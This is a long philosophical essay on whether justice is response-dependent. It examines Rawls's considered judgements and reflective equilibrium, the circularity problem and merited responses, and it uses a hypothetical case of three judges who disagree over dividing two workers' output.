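# Response-dependent accounts of justice and disagreement about what justice requires

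## Justice, considered judgements and response-dependence

Justice is a standard for assessing how laws, institutions and the people who run them treat individuals, and especially how they share out benefits and burdens. Philosophers disagree about what justice requires and about what makes something just. On a response-dependent account, something is just because certain people respond, or would respond, to it in a certain way under certain conditions. The usual comparison is with colour. On a view that goes back to John Locke in the seventeenth century, a tomato's redness is its power to produce a certain sensation in people who look at it.

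Disagreement weakens the comparison between justice and colour. People with ordinary eyesight mostly agree about the colour of tomatoes, but people who have thought carefully about wages, inheritance or taxation often disagree about what is just. If their responses are what makes things just, it is hard to say what is just when those responses conflict.

### Justice and moral rightness

The Institutes of Justinian, a sixth-century codification of Roman law, defines justice as the constant and perpetual will to give each person his due. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* entry, this is still the most plausible core definition, and it contains four ideas. First, justice concerns the claims of individuals, which may conflict. Second, denying people their due wrongs them, whereas declining to give to charity does not generally wrong anyone. Third, justice requires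 treating like cases alike. Fourth, justice applies only where the choices of an agent, either a person or an institution, affect the outcome. A talented person's early death from cancer is a calamity, but it is an injustice only in a metaphorical sense.

Most later work on justice starts from *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999), which is about the "basic structure" of society, meaning its political constitution and main economic and social arrangements. Rawls separated the concept of justice from conceptions of it. People who share the concept agree that institutions are just when they draw no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims. A conception specifies which distinctions are arbitrary and what balance is proper. Rawls admitted that separating the two settles no important questions, but it explains how two people with opposed views about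 taxation can be disagreeing about the same thing rather than meaning different things by "justice".

Justice in this sense is narrower than moral rightness. Aristotle distinguished "universal" justice, the whole of virtue towards other people, from a narrower "particular" justice. Mercy and charity are also virtues, and they can conflict with justice, as can economic efficiency. Rawls called justice one part of a wider social ideal and left open the possibility of a larger theory, "rightness as fairness", that would cover the other virtues.

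The word "justice" has more than one sense, though. Vallentyne's *Distributive Justice* lists five, including the moral permissibility of a distribution, fairness, and what people owe each other as a matter of right. Johannsen (2019), in *Conceptual Disagreement about Justice*, argues that some of these differences reflect a real theoretical dispute. Value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin treat justice as an input to practical reasoning, one value among several. Many liberals, including Rawls on Johannsen's reading, treat it as the output, the verdict on how institutions ought to be after all the relevant considerations have been weighed. That reading of Rawls is open to argument, given what he wrote about the wider social ideal. Johannsen gives the example of a person who cannot meet basic needs because of earlier imprudence, and thinks that leaving that person uncompensated may be fair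 but still wrong.

The narrower sense of justice, fairness in who gets what, is the useful one for questions about disagreement. Suppose a manager thinks a wage is unfair but would leave it alone because raising it would close the factory. She and a union official who wants the raise disagree about policy but may not disagree about justice, so a count of disagreements about justice should leave theirs out.

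### Considered judgements

Few people would want justice to depend on whatever anyone happens to say about it. Rawls's filter is the considered judgement. To make one, a person needs both the ability and the opportunity to judge correctly, and must want to get the answer right, or at least not want to get it wrong.

Ability here means a working sense of justice, which Rawls thought people of normal intellectual capacity develop by a certain age in normal social circumstances. Opportunity means being in a situation that provides what one needs to think the case through. The conditions exclude judgements that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from one answer. Rawls thought the same conditions pick out the judgements worth trusting on any subject, not only ethics. He compared the project with linguistics, where a theorist tries to find the principles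 behind native speakers' sense of which sentences are grammatical.

Rawls expected some distortions to survive in considered judgements even in favourable circumstances. He also expected people to revise these judgements as they worked towards reflective equilibrium, the state in which people's judgements and principles agree after they have weighed the relevant arguments. Considered judgements are much firmer on some subjects than on others. Rawls was confident that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, but he thought people have "much less assurance" about the correct distribution of wealth and authority, the subject of most arguments about distributive justice.

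### The basic formula

The philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989, as Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, recounts, for concepts that depend on concepts of our responses in specified conditions. Philosophers usually write such accounts as a schema with slots. For justice it reads:

**x is just if and only if, and because, respondents S would have response R to x in conditions C.**

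Colour is the easiest example. Let x be a tomato, S people with normal colour vision, R the experience of its looking red, and C ordinary daylight with the tomato in plain view. The tomato is red because it would look red to those people in that light. For a joke, S might be people who speak the language and have a sense of humour, R amusement, and C hearing the whole joke in a reasonable mood. Here the choice of S already matters, because a joke that amuses one audience can fail to amuse another.

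For justice, x is a law, an institution or a distribution. The subjects S might be the citizens of one country or all human beings, the response R might be approval or a judgement, and the conditions C might require only half an hour of calm, or full information and years of reflection. Antti Kauppinen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence*, points out that most ways of specifying S, R and C are absurd. His example is a theory on which the wrong actions are exactly those that would make J. Edgar Hoover snicker when he had just got up.

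Theorists have to rule out from the start any way of filling in S and C that makes the formula true of everything. For example, nobody thinks squareness depends on us, yet a thing is square if and only if it would look square to people who can identify shapes accurately by sight, in conditions good for doing so. This tells us nothing about squareness, because S and C are specified as whatever it takes to judge shapes correctly. Yates describes a test for this, due to Crispin Wright, which is to replace the empty conditions with substantial ones, such as good lighting and statistically normal observers, and see whether the claim can still be known without investigation. The claim about "red" plausibly can, but the claim about "square" cannot, since normal observers might turn out to misjudge some shapes.

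The test applies to considered judgements because Rawls's definition includes the ability to reach a *correct* decision. If that means reliability in detecting what is really just, then "x is just if and only if people would judge it just in a considered judgement" is as empty as the claim about squares. An account that explains justice in terms of considered judgements therefore has to describe the conditions for making them without mentioning correctness, such as that the person is calm, knows the relevant facts and has nothing at stake. Rawls's list of exclusions supplies many of these conditions, but it is a further question whether any such list would lead people to the same answer.

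### What explains what

The words "and because" in the formula add a claim about the order of explanation. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro accepts the proposal that the pious is what all the gods love. Socrates then argues that a thing is dear to the gods because they love it, just as a thing is being carried because somebody carries it. But Euthyphro also agrees that the gods love the pious because it is pious. If so, being pious and being dear to the gods cannot be the same property, even if all and only pious acts are dear to the gods.

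The same question arises for justice. Is a wage just because careful people judge it just, or do they judge it just because it is? The claim that a wage is just if and only if careful people judge it just is compatible with either answer. The response-dependent theorist is committed to the first, because they also claim that the judgement makes the wage just. Yates reports that Wright draws the contrast by saying that the judgements of normal observers may *determine* which things are red, but only *reflect* which things are square.

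Judgements can play two roles, which are easily confused. In a constitutive role, they make something just. In an evidential role, they are a sign of what is just independently of them. A jury's guilty verdict plays both roles, but for different facts. It makes the defendant a convicted person, and it is evidence, good or bad, that he committed the crime. Further investigation could show that he didn't commit the crime, but not that the jury was wrong about whether it convicted him.

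The significance of disagreement depends on whether considered judgements are evidence of what justice requires or constitute it. If they are evidence, two conflicting judgements are like two thermometers that give different readings in the same room. At least one is wrong, but the room still has a temperature. Similarly, the conflict should make us less confident about what justice requires, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether there is a fact about it. If considered judgements constitute justice, a conflict between them puts the existence of that fact in doubt.

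Rawls is hard to place here, so writers should borrow his vocabulary with care. He treated considered judgements as a class of facts against which to check proposed principles, which suggests that they are evidence about justice. Yet he also wrote that on a contract theory the moral facts depend on which principles people would pick in the "original position", an imagined situation in which they choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. That claim is constitutive, but it makes the moral facts depend on a hypothetical choice of principles, not on anyone's considered judgement about a wage or a tax. Kauppinen classes views of this sort as constructivist. They resemble response-dependent views, but they explain moral facts mainly by norms of practical reason rather than by human reactions.

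Rippon, Zala and colleagues argue in *Thinking about justice* that evidence about what people think, such as widespread support for the death penalty, cannot by itself answer a question about what people are due. A response-dependent theorist can accept nearly all of this, even though the gap between "is" and "ought" might seem to be a problem for any constitutive view. Polls record people's current and often hurried opinions, while the formula concerns what they would think in conditions C. No poll could establish the formula itself, because it is a philosophical claim that links facts about responses to facts about justice, and it needs a philosophical defence.

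### The case for response-dependence

Part of that defence is about knowledge. If justice were a feature of the world wholly independent of minds, we would need to explain how people detect it, and they have no obvious organ for doing so. A response-dependent account makes this easier to explain. Whether a law is just depends on how people would react to it in certain conditions, so people can learn about justice by getting into those conditions, or close to them, and seeing how they react. Kauppinen adds that such accounts give some explanation of why certain moral standards are correct, namely that people would endorse them from the relevant standpoint, whereas a rival view may have to treat their correctness as a brute fact.

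He also cites Jesse Prinz's argument from variety. Prinz lists immoral acts, among them lying, hoarding, polluting and vandalising, and asks what they have in common besides our disapproval. A similar list for injustice could include a bribed judge, a hereditary parliament and a wage that depends on the worker's sex. The argument is suggestive at best, since someone who believes that facts about justice are independent of our reactions can answer that all of these deny people their due. They would then have to explain what people are due without appealing to our reactions.

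The other part of the defence is about motivation. Michael Smith set it out in 1989 in his contribution to Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a symposium on theories that analyse value in terms of dispositions to respond. He began with three claims, each plausible taken alone:

1. Moral judgements express beliefs.
2. Someone who makes a moral judgement necessarily has some motivation to act on it.
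3. Motivation requires desire.

Together, the three claims imply a necessary link between a belief and a desire. But beliefs and desires seem to be separate, and a person could apparently hold any belief about the world without having any particular desire. Most philosophers had responded by giving up one of the three claims. Emotivists, who take moral judgements to express feelings, dropped the first. Philippa Foot and Peter Railton dropped the second, and John McDowell dropped the third.

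Smith's proposal keeps all three claims. On his account, to believe that an act is right is to believe that one would desire to do it if one deliberated soundly. A person can hold that belief and still have no motivation to act, for example because she is exhausted or depressed, but she is then irrational by the standard of her own belief. So Smith can keep a qualified form of the second claim, that a moral judgement motivates anyone who is thinking rationally.

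Smith was writing about right action, not institutions, but his idea extends to institutions fairly easily. To believe that a pay scale is unjust would be, in part, to believe that one would want to change it if one deliberated soundly. This would explain why it is odd for someone to call a practice deeply unjust and then add that she couldn't care less.

Sun (2026), in *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, a commentary on a book by Marko Jurjako, observes that the puzzle is only a problem for people who accept a strong version of the second claim, which many believers in independent moral facts reject. Smith's analysis also relies on desires that *all* rational creatures would have if they reasoned well. He conceded that if no principles of reason lead them to those desires, judgements that something is right are strictly speaking false, unless we revise the idea of rightness, perhaps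 in the direction of relativism, the view that the truth of a moral claim depends on a person's or group's standards. His solution to the problem of motivation therefore depends partly on the assumption that rational people would end up agreeing.

### The main doubt

Ordinary moral talk seems to aim at something beyond anybody's reactions. This is why Smith built agreement into his account, and it is also the main reason for doubting response-dependence. Smith noted that if one person prefers Turner's paintings and another prefers Pollock's, they can put the difference down to taste. But if one says that an action is morally worthwhile and the other denies it, we conclude at once that somebody is mistaken and ask for reasons. Foot had compared moral people to the citizens of besieged Leningrad, who fought for their city because they loved it and needed no further justification. Smith answered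 that someone who cares about justice thinks it is a mistake to care only for oneself, whereas a Leningrader does not think a Berliner is mistaken in loving Berlin.

A thought experiment by Simon Blackburn, which Yates discusses, supports the same conclusion. If everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, it would not become permissible; everyone would just have got worse. Defenders of response-dependence usually reply by tying S to people as they *actually* are, so that a future change in our reactions would not change the moral facts. Railton pointed out a problem with this reply. If later generations lose some attitude of ours, such as the importance we attach to biological kinship, the theory implies that they are blind to something valuable, even where it seems more natural to think that what is good for them has changed. The reply also doesn't help with disagreement among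 actual people, including Blackburn's critics and defenders and everyone else now arguing about wages, because it only prevents future people's reactions from changing the standard.

Sun, who thinks reasons for action are response-dependent, presses the point about ordinary talk in a different way. Suppose people have the concept of a moral reason because they want to mark certain things as important regardless of what anyone cares about. Then a theorist who concludes that nothing is important in that way, and offers a mind-dependent replacement, ought to explain why we should keep the concept at all.

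Ordinary people may never have meant that justice is independent of us. In some experiments, researchers describe two parties who disagree about a moral question and ask whether both could be correct, and a fair number of participants say yes. Sun doubts that this shows much. Participants may be imagining that the two parties face different situations, and almost everyone agrees that an act can be permissible in one situation and not in another. Participants are also more likely to say that somebody is mistaken when the act seems seriously wrong, such as robbing a bank or selling children. Sun argues that how bad an act is should have no bearing on whether its badness is independent of us, so the answers may not be about independence at all. The present evidence about ordinary usage doesn't clearly support either side.

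### Two workers and three judges

In a hypothetical case, two workers, X and Y, work the same hours for the same employer. X makes 70 units and Y makes 30, and the employer has to divide the value of all 100 between them. X made 20 of the 40 extra units through greater effort and the other 20 because the employer, drawing lots, gave X a better machine.

Ana, Ben and Cal know all of this and have no stake in the result. They are calm, have taken their time and want to get the answer right. On reflection, each reaches a different view.

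| | X's share | Y's share | What may justify a larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 50 | Neither effort nor the machine |
| Ben | 70 | 30 | Both effort and the machine |
| Cal | 60 | 40 | Effort only |

Cal reaches his figure by removing only the effect of luck. With a machine like Y's, X would have made 50 units to Y's 30. The 20 extra units from the better machine are nobody's achievement, so Cal splits them evenly, which gives X 60 and Y 40. His view is a small-scale version of luck egalitarianism, on which inequalities are just if they come from choice but not if they come from luck.

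All three share Rawls's concept of justice. They agree that the division should draw no arbitrary distinction between X and Y, but differ over whether effort and the luck of the draw are arbitrary. Each thinks the other two divisions would wrong one of the workers. As described, all three judgements are considered judgements.

If those judgements are only evidence, at least two of the three judges have made a mistake, and the task is to find out which. The constitutive reading can't explain the disagreement this way. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (Vallentyne 1995) states the schema so that *every* being of the relevant sort must respond in the relevant way. If Ana, Ben and Cal are the respondents, none of their three divisions is just. If it is enough that *some* respondent judges a division to be just, all three are just, although the employer can carry out only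 one and each judge thinks the other two divisions wrong somebody. So when respondents meet every condition in C and still respond differently, which division, if any, does the formula make just?

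## Which reaction settles what is just

Ana, Ben and Cal differed in their judgements about how to divide the value of the two workers' output. Besides judging arrangements, people want them to continue or stop, get angry about them, and accept or reject the principles behind them. One person's reactions to the same arrangement can conflict, so a response-dependent theorist has to say which of these reactions is R in the basic formula.

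Ben thought that X should get 70 and Y 30. Suppose also that a year earlier all the workers, including X, voted to share the takings equally, however much each made. Ben accepts the principle that a division is just if it follows a rule that everyone affected freely agreed to in advance. But when he looks at the two pay packets, it still seems to him that X has received less than X is due, and he is angry on X's behalf. He also knows that Y supports a sick father, and he hopes the employer will leave the equal split alone.

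| If R is | Ben's reaction to the equal split | With Ben as sole respondent, the split is |
|---|---|---|
| A judgement about the case | It is unfair to X | Unjust |
| Desire | He wants it to stand | Just |
| Anger | He is angry on X's behalf | Unjust |
| Acceptance of a principle | He accepts one that permits it | Just |

Further reflection might reconcile some of these reactions. Ben could decide that the vote settles what X is due and change his judgement about the case, but his anger might persist. Shoemaker (2017), in *Response-Dependent Responsibility*, gives the example of a serial killer's mother who weeps at news of his execution although she sincerely judges him worthless. Ben's hope for Y doesn't conflict with his judgement, since wanting Y to have the money is different from thinking that Y is due it.

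### Four candidates

Crispin Wright took the relevant response to be judgement, by which he meant endorsing what a sentence affirms. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, he thought reactions such as nausea or amusement were too coarse for subjects like morality and politics. Judgement suits justice well. Someone judging can distinguish a 60/40 division from a 70/30 one, for which feelings are probably too coarse, and a judgement that something is just can't turn out to be about kindness or efficiency instead. But relying on judgement brings the notion of justice into the formula meant to explain it, and a belief doesn't obviously move anyone to act.

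Desire has neither drawback. We can describe wanting something without mentioning justice, and wanting something is already a motive. But people want things for many different reasons. Jaffro (2015), in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, imagines someone who hates his neighbour's garden dwarfs but believes that fully rational agents would want him to keep quiet about them. They might want this because the neighbour has a right to put dwarfs in his own garden, because the remark would hurt him, or because the two must go on living next to each other. Only the neighbour's right is a matter of justice, but the desire is the same in every case. Approval has the same problem unless we specify that it is approval of something *as just*, and then we are relying on judgement again. Favouring something can also involve different responses. Lillehammer (2000) notes that one can pursue happiness,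 desire it or believe it rational to pursue.

Desire is also less closely linked to motivation than it first seems, at least in Michael Smith's version, where a moral judgement is a belief about what one *would* desire if fully rational. Jaffro objects that having this belief is not the same as having the desire, so Smith has to say that the belief causes the desire in a rational person, a weaker connection than he wanted. Smith also considered a depressed person who knows her own limits, and held that her reasons depend on what her rational self would want her *depressed* self to do. Jaffro replies that the rational self would then recommend caution instead of demanding morality. This reply is more damaging for justice than for action in general. A nervous clerk's rational self might want her to ignore a colleague's underpayment because she would make a mess of complaining, but the underpayment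 would be no less unjust.

Anger seems more closely connected to justice. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the British philosopher P. F. Strawson discussed "reactive attitudes", our emotional responses to other people's good or ill will towards us. They include resentment, which is anger at how someone has treated oneself, and indignation, which is anger on another's behalf. Injustice wrongs somebody, and people typically feel resentment or indignation when they think somebody has been wronged. These emotions also motivate people to complain or retaliate.

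Anger is too broad a test of injustice. Shoemaker's examples of conduct that provokes it include a spouse who forgets to buy milk and a friend who visits you in hospital only because it is her Christian duty. Neither is a failure of distributive justice. Anger can also be missing where there is injustice, since people who have known only bad treatment may not resent it. And because anger is a reaction to injustice, the theorist still has to say what makes something just. The absence of anger is not enough, since a regulation about the size of envelopes would then count as a just law merely because it angers no one.

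Acceptance of a principle is steadier than anger and covers cases nobody has considered yet. It also suits laws and institutions, which work through general rules. But people accept principles for reasons unconnected with justice, as when an employer and a union agree on a pay formula to end a strike. Accepting a principle can also fail to settle what is just in a particular case. Ben and Cal could both accept that pay should match contribution but disagree about whether the extra units X produces because of a better machine count as X's contribution.

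P. S. Greenspan proposes a social version, in which the response belongs to a group. Roughly, an act is wrong if a viable moral code would forbid it. Emotion enters through upbringing. Adults teach children the word "wrong", the rules and the feeling of guilt together, so moral language in general moves people to act, though a particular judgement may not. For example, someone can sincerely think it wrong to eat factory-farmed animals and go on eating them. This is a more believable account of motivation than Smith's, but it depends on what makes a code viable. Greenspan explains viability in terms of social flourishing, and concedes that we may have to rely on moral intuition to rule out practices such as slavery, which some might otherwise defend as good for the group.

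### The circularity problem

If R is the judgement that x is just, the formula becomes "x is just if and only if, and because, the respondents would judge x to be just in conditions C". This can't be a definition, because it wouldn't explain "just" to someone who didn't know the word. Replacing the second "just" with its supposed definition gives "the respondents would judge that the respondents would judge x to be just", and each further replacement adds another layer without removing the word.

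John McDowell and David Wiggins thought that a circular account could still be informative. In *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, McDowell (1988) argues from the case of the comic. To explain the comic by our reaction to it, we need to say what the reaction is. An inclination to laugh won't do, because people also laugh from embarrassment. Amusement is a better answer, but perhaps we can only describe amusement as finding something comic. Then we can't describe the feeling first and explain the comic as its product. It doesn't follow that things are comic independently of us. Simon Blackburn had asked whether things' moral features are the parents of our sentiments or their children, and McDowell suggested that they might be siblings. Wiggins wrote that the funny and our amusement are "made for one another".

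Such an account is informative because it implies that nobody could fully grasp the comic without a capacity for amusement, whereas someone who had never seen a square could identify one by measuring its sides and angles. Similarly, one might hold that nobody could fully grasp injustice without some sense of what it is to be wronged.

A theorist who answers the charge of circularity in McDowell's way can keep the "if and only if" in the basic formula but has to give up the claim that people's judgements *make* things just. That claim rests on the "and because", which gives the response priority over justice, whereas McDowell treats the two as siblings, with neither prior to the other.

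McDowell instead offers a way to earn the right to talk about truth in ethics. We have to show that some ethical responses have better reasons behind them than others, and we may use any of our ethical concepts that survive criticism to do so. Blackburn objected that this avoids explaining how ethics fits into a world of ordinary facts. McDowell replied that we cannot list the facts before asking which statements, including ethical ones, are true. He admitted that the attempt to earn this right might fail, and in the case of humour he warned against giving a bogus objectivity to one sensibility among several. Ana and Ben could each follow his method, arguing from their other ethical beliefs, and he does not guarantee that they would reach the same conclusion.

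A worse kind of circularity comes from the choice of respondents or conditions. Jaffro thinks it harmless to say that a thing is funny if and only if suitable observers find it funny. But if we add that suitable observers must have a sense of the comic, we have assumed what we set out to explain. Wright's rule against "whatever it takes" conditions excludes some of these cases. He added a second rule, that the conditions must not presuppose any facts about which things have the property. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Pettit and Frank Jackson similarly required that the conditions count as favourable on independent grounds. They accepted that observers in such conditions might then fail to converge on any property.

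Wright tried his rules on the judgement that Jones's remark was culpably insensitive. The judge must examine Jones's motives and the foreseeable consequences, make no mistakes of logic or non-moral fact, and pay full attention. We can check all this without moral assumptions. But a callous judge could meet all these conditions and still judge wrongly, so Wright added that the judge must be morally suitable, for instance by accepting the right moral principles. That condition breaks both rules, because it comes close to guaranteeing a correct judgement and because nobody can tell who meets it without already knowing some moral facts. He concluded that moral qualities are not like colours in this respect, and he didn't think they were like shapes either.

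In the two workers' case, Ana, Ben and Cal all meet the non-moral conditions. If we try to choose between them by also requiring a sound sense of justice, we have to know which of them has it, and we can hardly know that without knowing which division is just. A theorist can avoid this circularity by leaving the requirement out, but the account then yields three different answers about which division is just.

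The description of R can cause the same trouble. Many philosophers now use "resentment" for an emotion that includes a judgement that somebody has done wrong, so Shoemaker writes instead about anger, which he thinks involves no such judgement. But Justin D'Arms describes a view of David Velleman's on which an unsettled excitement develops into an emotion through the way a person interprets it. If Velleman is right, Ben's agitation may count as indignation only because he already thinks that X has been wronged.

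### Caused and merited responses

So far R has been a response that the thing would in fact cause in people. Many philosophers prefer to say that a thing has value if it *merits* a response. *Are Moral Qualities Response-dependent?* (Cuneo 2001) attributes to McDowell the proposal that moral qualities are dispositions to elicit merited responses in appropriate agents. According to *McDowell, Williams, and Intuitionism*, when someone responds in the way a thing merits, things are as they rationally ought to be.

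The most developed account of this kind is about blame. Most philosophers think we should hold people responsible because they are responsible. Strawson argued the reverse, that people are responsible because we should hold them responsible, and Shoemaker defends him. Shoemaker lists things that make people angry, such as a punch in a bar, a workman who throws slates off a roof without looking, and a driver who kills a dog while texting, and asks what makes these people all blameworthy. The usual answer is that they did something bad voluntarily, knowingly and under their own control. But the workman never realised he was endangering anyone. And if two drivers text equally recklessly and only one hits a dog, many people think that driver deserves more anger, although both had the same knowledge and control.

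Shoemaker also cites studies he ran with David Faraci. They asked people about a dictator's son who grew up with his father's values and beats peasants on a whim. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated his blameworthiness at about 5, compared with about 6 for someone without that excuse, so moral ignorance from childhood reduced the blame only slightly. Shoemaker concludes that blameworthy people have only one thing in common, which is that they merit anger. He presents this as shifting the burden of proof, which seems right, since an opponent can say that we are often angry with people who don't deserve it.

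He has three reasons for preferring merited anger to the anger people would actually feel. First, when we justify blame, we point to what the person did ("You broke your promise!") rather than to how most people would react. Second, typical anger can be mistaken, as it would be in a community that resented people with profound intellectual disabilities. Third, it is hard to say what the standard conditions for anger would be. All three reasons also apply to anger about pay. Appealing to merit also allows that a reaction can be fitting even when there is good reason not to show it. A joke can be funny at a funeral, and Ben may have good reason to hide his anger from Y.

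The drawback is that "merits" is itself an evaluative word. Ana thinks the equal split wrongs nobody, so she thinks Ben's anger is unmerited, while Ben thinks it is merited. Both can accept that a division is unjust if and only if it merits indignation without coming any closer to agreeing about this one.

Shoemaker discusses a similar dispute, over whether someone merits anger for failing to notice a partner's new hairstyle. The two sides can first check that neither is tired, depressed or missing some fact. Then they can ask what makes the other a good judge, since a coddled or brutal upbringing may have damaged someone's sense of anger. Shoemaker allows that one person's sensibility can be objectively more refined than another's, as a sommelier's is. But if both are equally refined and still disagree, he thinks there may be nothing further to appeal to. That is harder to accept about wages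 or taxes than about a hairstyle, because somebody has to decide who gets the money.

It is also unclear how much an account of what merits anger differs from an account of what causes it. Shoemaker says that certain features merit anger because human beings are built to respond to them with anger, provided that their sensibilities are working properly. If "properly" means only "as is statistically normal", typical anger can't be mistaken after all. If it means more, we need a standard for a good sense of anger, and Wright's worry about the morally suitable judge applies again.

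Spencer Smith's *On the Metaphysics of Relation-Response Properties* (2024) helps explain why talk of merit settles so little. Words such as "blameworthy" and "laughable" seem to stand for relations to responses, such as being worthy of blame. Following Gideon Rosen, Smith separates three questions: what blameworthiness is, under what conditions someone is blameworthy, and why those are the conditions. Acting from ill will, for example, may make someone blameworthy without being what blameworthiness is.

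The same questions apply to injustice. Suppose that to be unjust is to merit indignation. (This needs a separate argument, because "unjust", unlike "blameworthy", doesn't contain the name of a response.) Ana and Ben still disagree about when a division merits indignation, since Ben thinks it does if it ignores output and Ana doesn't. People who accept this account of injustice can also disagree about whether human sensibilities or independent moral facts explain why the conditions for meriting indignation are what they are. Spencer Smith argues that nearly everything important in the dispute over response-dependence remains open after both sides accept that blameworthiness is a relation to blame.

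### Choosing a reaction

A good candidate for R should at least be about justice specifically, which counts heavily against desire and somewhat against anger. It should also help explain why people who think something unjust tend to do something about it. Anger meets this requirement well, and judgement meets it well enough if Greenspan is right that the connection only has to hold for the most part. R should also be stable, because a law shouldn't become just when its critics are tired. Principles and carefully formed judgements tend to outlast moods, although a settled prejudice is also stable.

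These criteria favour different reactions, and weighing them is partly a moral matter. If R is acceptance of a principle, Ben's reaction makes the equal split just, because the workers agreed to it. If R is his anger or his judgement about the case, the split is unjust, because X produced more. People who think agreements settle what workers are due will tend to favour the first choice, and people who care more about desert will tend to favour one of the others. But some objections to a candidate aren't moral. For example, one can reject desire because it doesn't distinguish justice from kindness.

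Considered judgement looks like the best choice overall. It is certain to be about justice, and it lets Ben take account of his anger, his sympathy for Y and the principle behind the vote. A theorist who chooses it must accept that the formula doesn't define justice. Choosing it also doesn't favour Ben over Ana, who has her own considered judgement, so a theorist who wants a single answer has to get it from the selection of respondents, the conditions or a rule for combining their judgements.

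## Whose judgements count

With considered judgement as R, the theorist must choose S, the people whose judgements make a division just. Suppose, as in Vallentyne's version of the formula, that a division is just only if every member of S judges it just. The main candidates for S give these results for the 100 units that X and Y produced.

| If the respondents are | The just division is |
|---|---|
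| Whoever is speaking | 50/50 when Ana speaks, 70/30 when Ben does, 60/40 when Cal does |
| One philosopher, say Cal | 60/40 |
| All competent judges, including these three | None |
| A political community | Whichever its members agree on, if they agree |
| All living humans | None |
| All possible people | None, and perhaps no law or institution is just either |

When everyone has to agree, adding people to S can destroy agreement but can't create it. Once S includes Ana, Ben and Cal, enlarging it won't help. We are sure to get an answer only if S has one member, either the speaker or the lone philosopher. But if the speaker's judgement settles the matter, Ana and Ben both speak truly and it is hard to see what they disagree about, a problem that relativists about the word "just" try to solve. If Cal's judgement settles it for everybody, Ana can ask why Cal should have that authority.

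Counting the judgements of very large groups also has odd consequences. If the group is all living humans, the death of a law's last critic could make the law just. If it is all possible people, almost no law would be just, because for almost any law there is some possible person who is calm, informed and disinterested and still condemns it. Michael Smith hoped that such people would turn out not to be fully rational, but nobody has shown this.

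### From competent judges to the reader

Rawls gave his first answer in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He started from the decisions of "competent moral judges", people of at least normal intelligence who know the facts of the case and what an average person knows about the world. They are also reasonable, which for Rawls meant looking for reasons on both sides, keeping an open mind and allowing for their own biases. Finally, they are sympathetic enough to imagine every interest at stake as if it were their own and give each the same care.

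Rawls deliberately did not require competent judges to accept particular moral principles. He wanted to support principles by showing that competent judges' decisions already fit them, and this argument would have been circular if judges had to accept those principles to count as competent.

In 1951 he also required considered judgements to be stable from judge to judge. If a third of competent judges decided a type of case one way, a third decided it the opposite way and the rest couldn't say, he would have counted none of their judgements, because he thought it unreasonable to trust a judgement that competent people dispute. So although Ana, Ben and Cal make considered judgements by the definition in *A Theory of Justice*, they don't by this earlier one, if competent judges in general split as they do. (A reader's opinion about X and Y wouldn't qualify either, since Rawls then excluded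 judgements about hypothetical cases.)

The case might still have an answer. The theorist next looks for principles that reproduce, case by case, the judgements on which competent judges agree, and those principles may also cover the two workers. Rawls counted it in a principle's favour if nearly all competent judges, after discussion, accepted the way it settled disputed cases, and also if judges tended to give up their own judgements when they found that these conflicted with the principle.

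Rawls had dropped the panel of judges by the time he wrote *A Theory of Justice*. He kept conditions such as being calm and having nothing to gain, but no longer required judges to agree. He thought that describing one educated person's sense of justice might be a good beginning, and wrote that only the reader's views and his own counted in the book.

In context, Rawls's remark is closer to a working method than to a claim about what makes things just, though it sounds like such a claim when read alone. He has just said that he won't ask whether one person's principles match another's. He assumes that people's principles are either roughly the same or divided along a few lines represented by the traditional theories, and he says that if people's conceptions do differ, how they differ is "a matter of first importance". In the sentence after the remark, he gives other people's opinions a role,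 but only "to clear our own heads".

### Reflective equilibrium, narrow and wide

The reader has to work towards reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Ben's attempt might go like this.

He begins with judgements he is confident about, including that X should get 70. He looks for a principle that explains them and settles on pay in proportion to output. Then he tries it on other cases. Suppose the lot had given the better machine to Y and added 20 units to Y's output. Each worker would have made 50, and Ben's principle would have paid them equally, although X worked harder. If that seems wrong to him, he can change the principle so that it rewards only effort, which commits him to Cal's division. Or he can keep the principle and decide that equal pay would have been right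 after all. He continues until his principles and judgements agree.

Ben reaches a *narrow* equilibrium if he considers only principles close to what he already thinks and makes small corrections. To reach a *wide* one, he would have to consider every principle he might plausibly accept, with all the arguments for and against. He would also consider devices such as the original position, and background theories from economics, psychology and the rest of philosophy. He might read about free will, come to doubt that people are responsible even for how hard they work, and so move closer to Ana's view. Rawls thought that moral philosophy should aim for wide equilibrium, though he doubted that anyone could reach it.

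The philosopher Norman Daniels, who developed the idea furthest, required background theories to have support from somewhere other than the judgements that already support the principles. If Ana's only reason for doubting that people are responsible for their efforts is that she wants equal shares, her doubt adds nothing to the case for equal shares.

Ben could end up at any of the three divisions. Rawls allowed that the reflective equilibrium a person reaches may depend on where they start or how their reflection proceeds, so even one person may have more than one possible equilibrium.

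### The charge of subjectivism

Peter Singer, R. M. Hare and Richard Brandt all thought that a method like this makes the right answer depend on who reflects. Weissbord quotes their main passages in *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories*. Singer objected that a moral theory's validity would vary with whose considered judgements we test it against. If two people lived in societies with different judgements, different theories might be valid for each of them, and neither person would be wrong in any sense.

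In a hostile 1973 review, Hare accused Rawls of relying on "a cosy unanimity" with like-minded readers. He argued that checking a theory against people's moral opinions can support an anthropological claim about what they think one ought to do, but not a claim about what one ought to do. Brandt objected to starting from our moral convictions, which come largely from the tradition we grew up in. In his view, holding a conviction firmly gives it no better status than fiction, and making such convictions consistent may be just "a reshuffling of moral prejudices".

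O'Neil defended Rawls in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure* (1976), arguing that Rawls uses only judgements on which competent judges agree, and that objectivity in ethics, as in science, requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles. He added that any moral argument has to appeal to a consensus at some point, which is hard to deny. But his reading of Rawls fits the 1951 paper better than the book, where Rawls doesn't restrict considered judgements to those on which competent judges agree.

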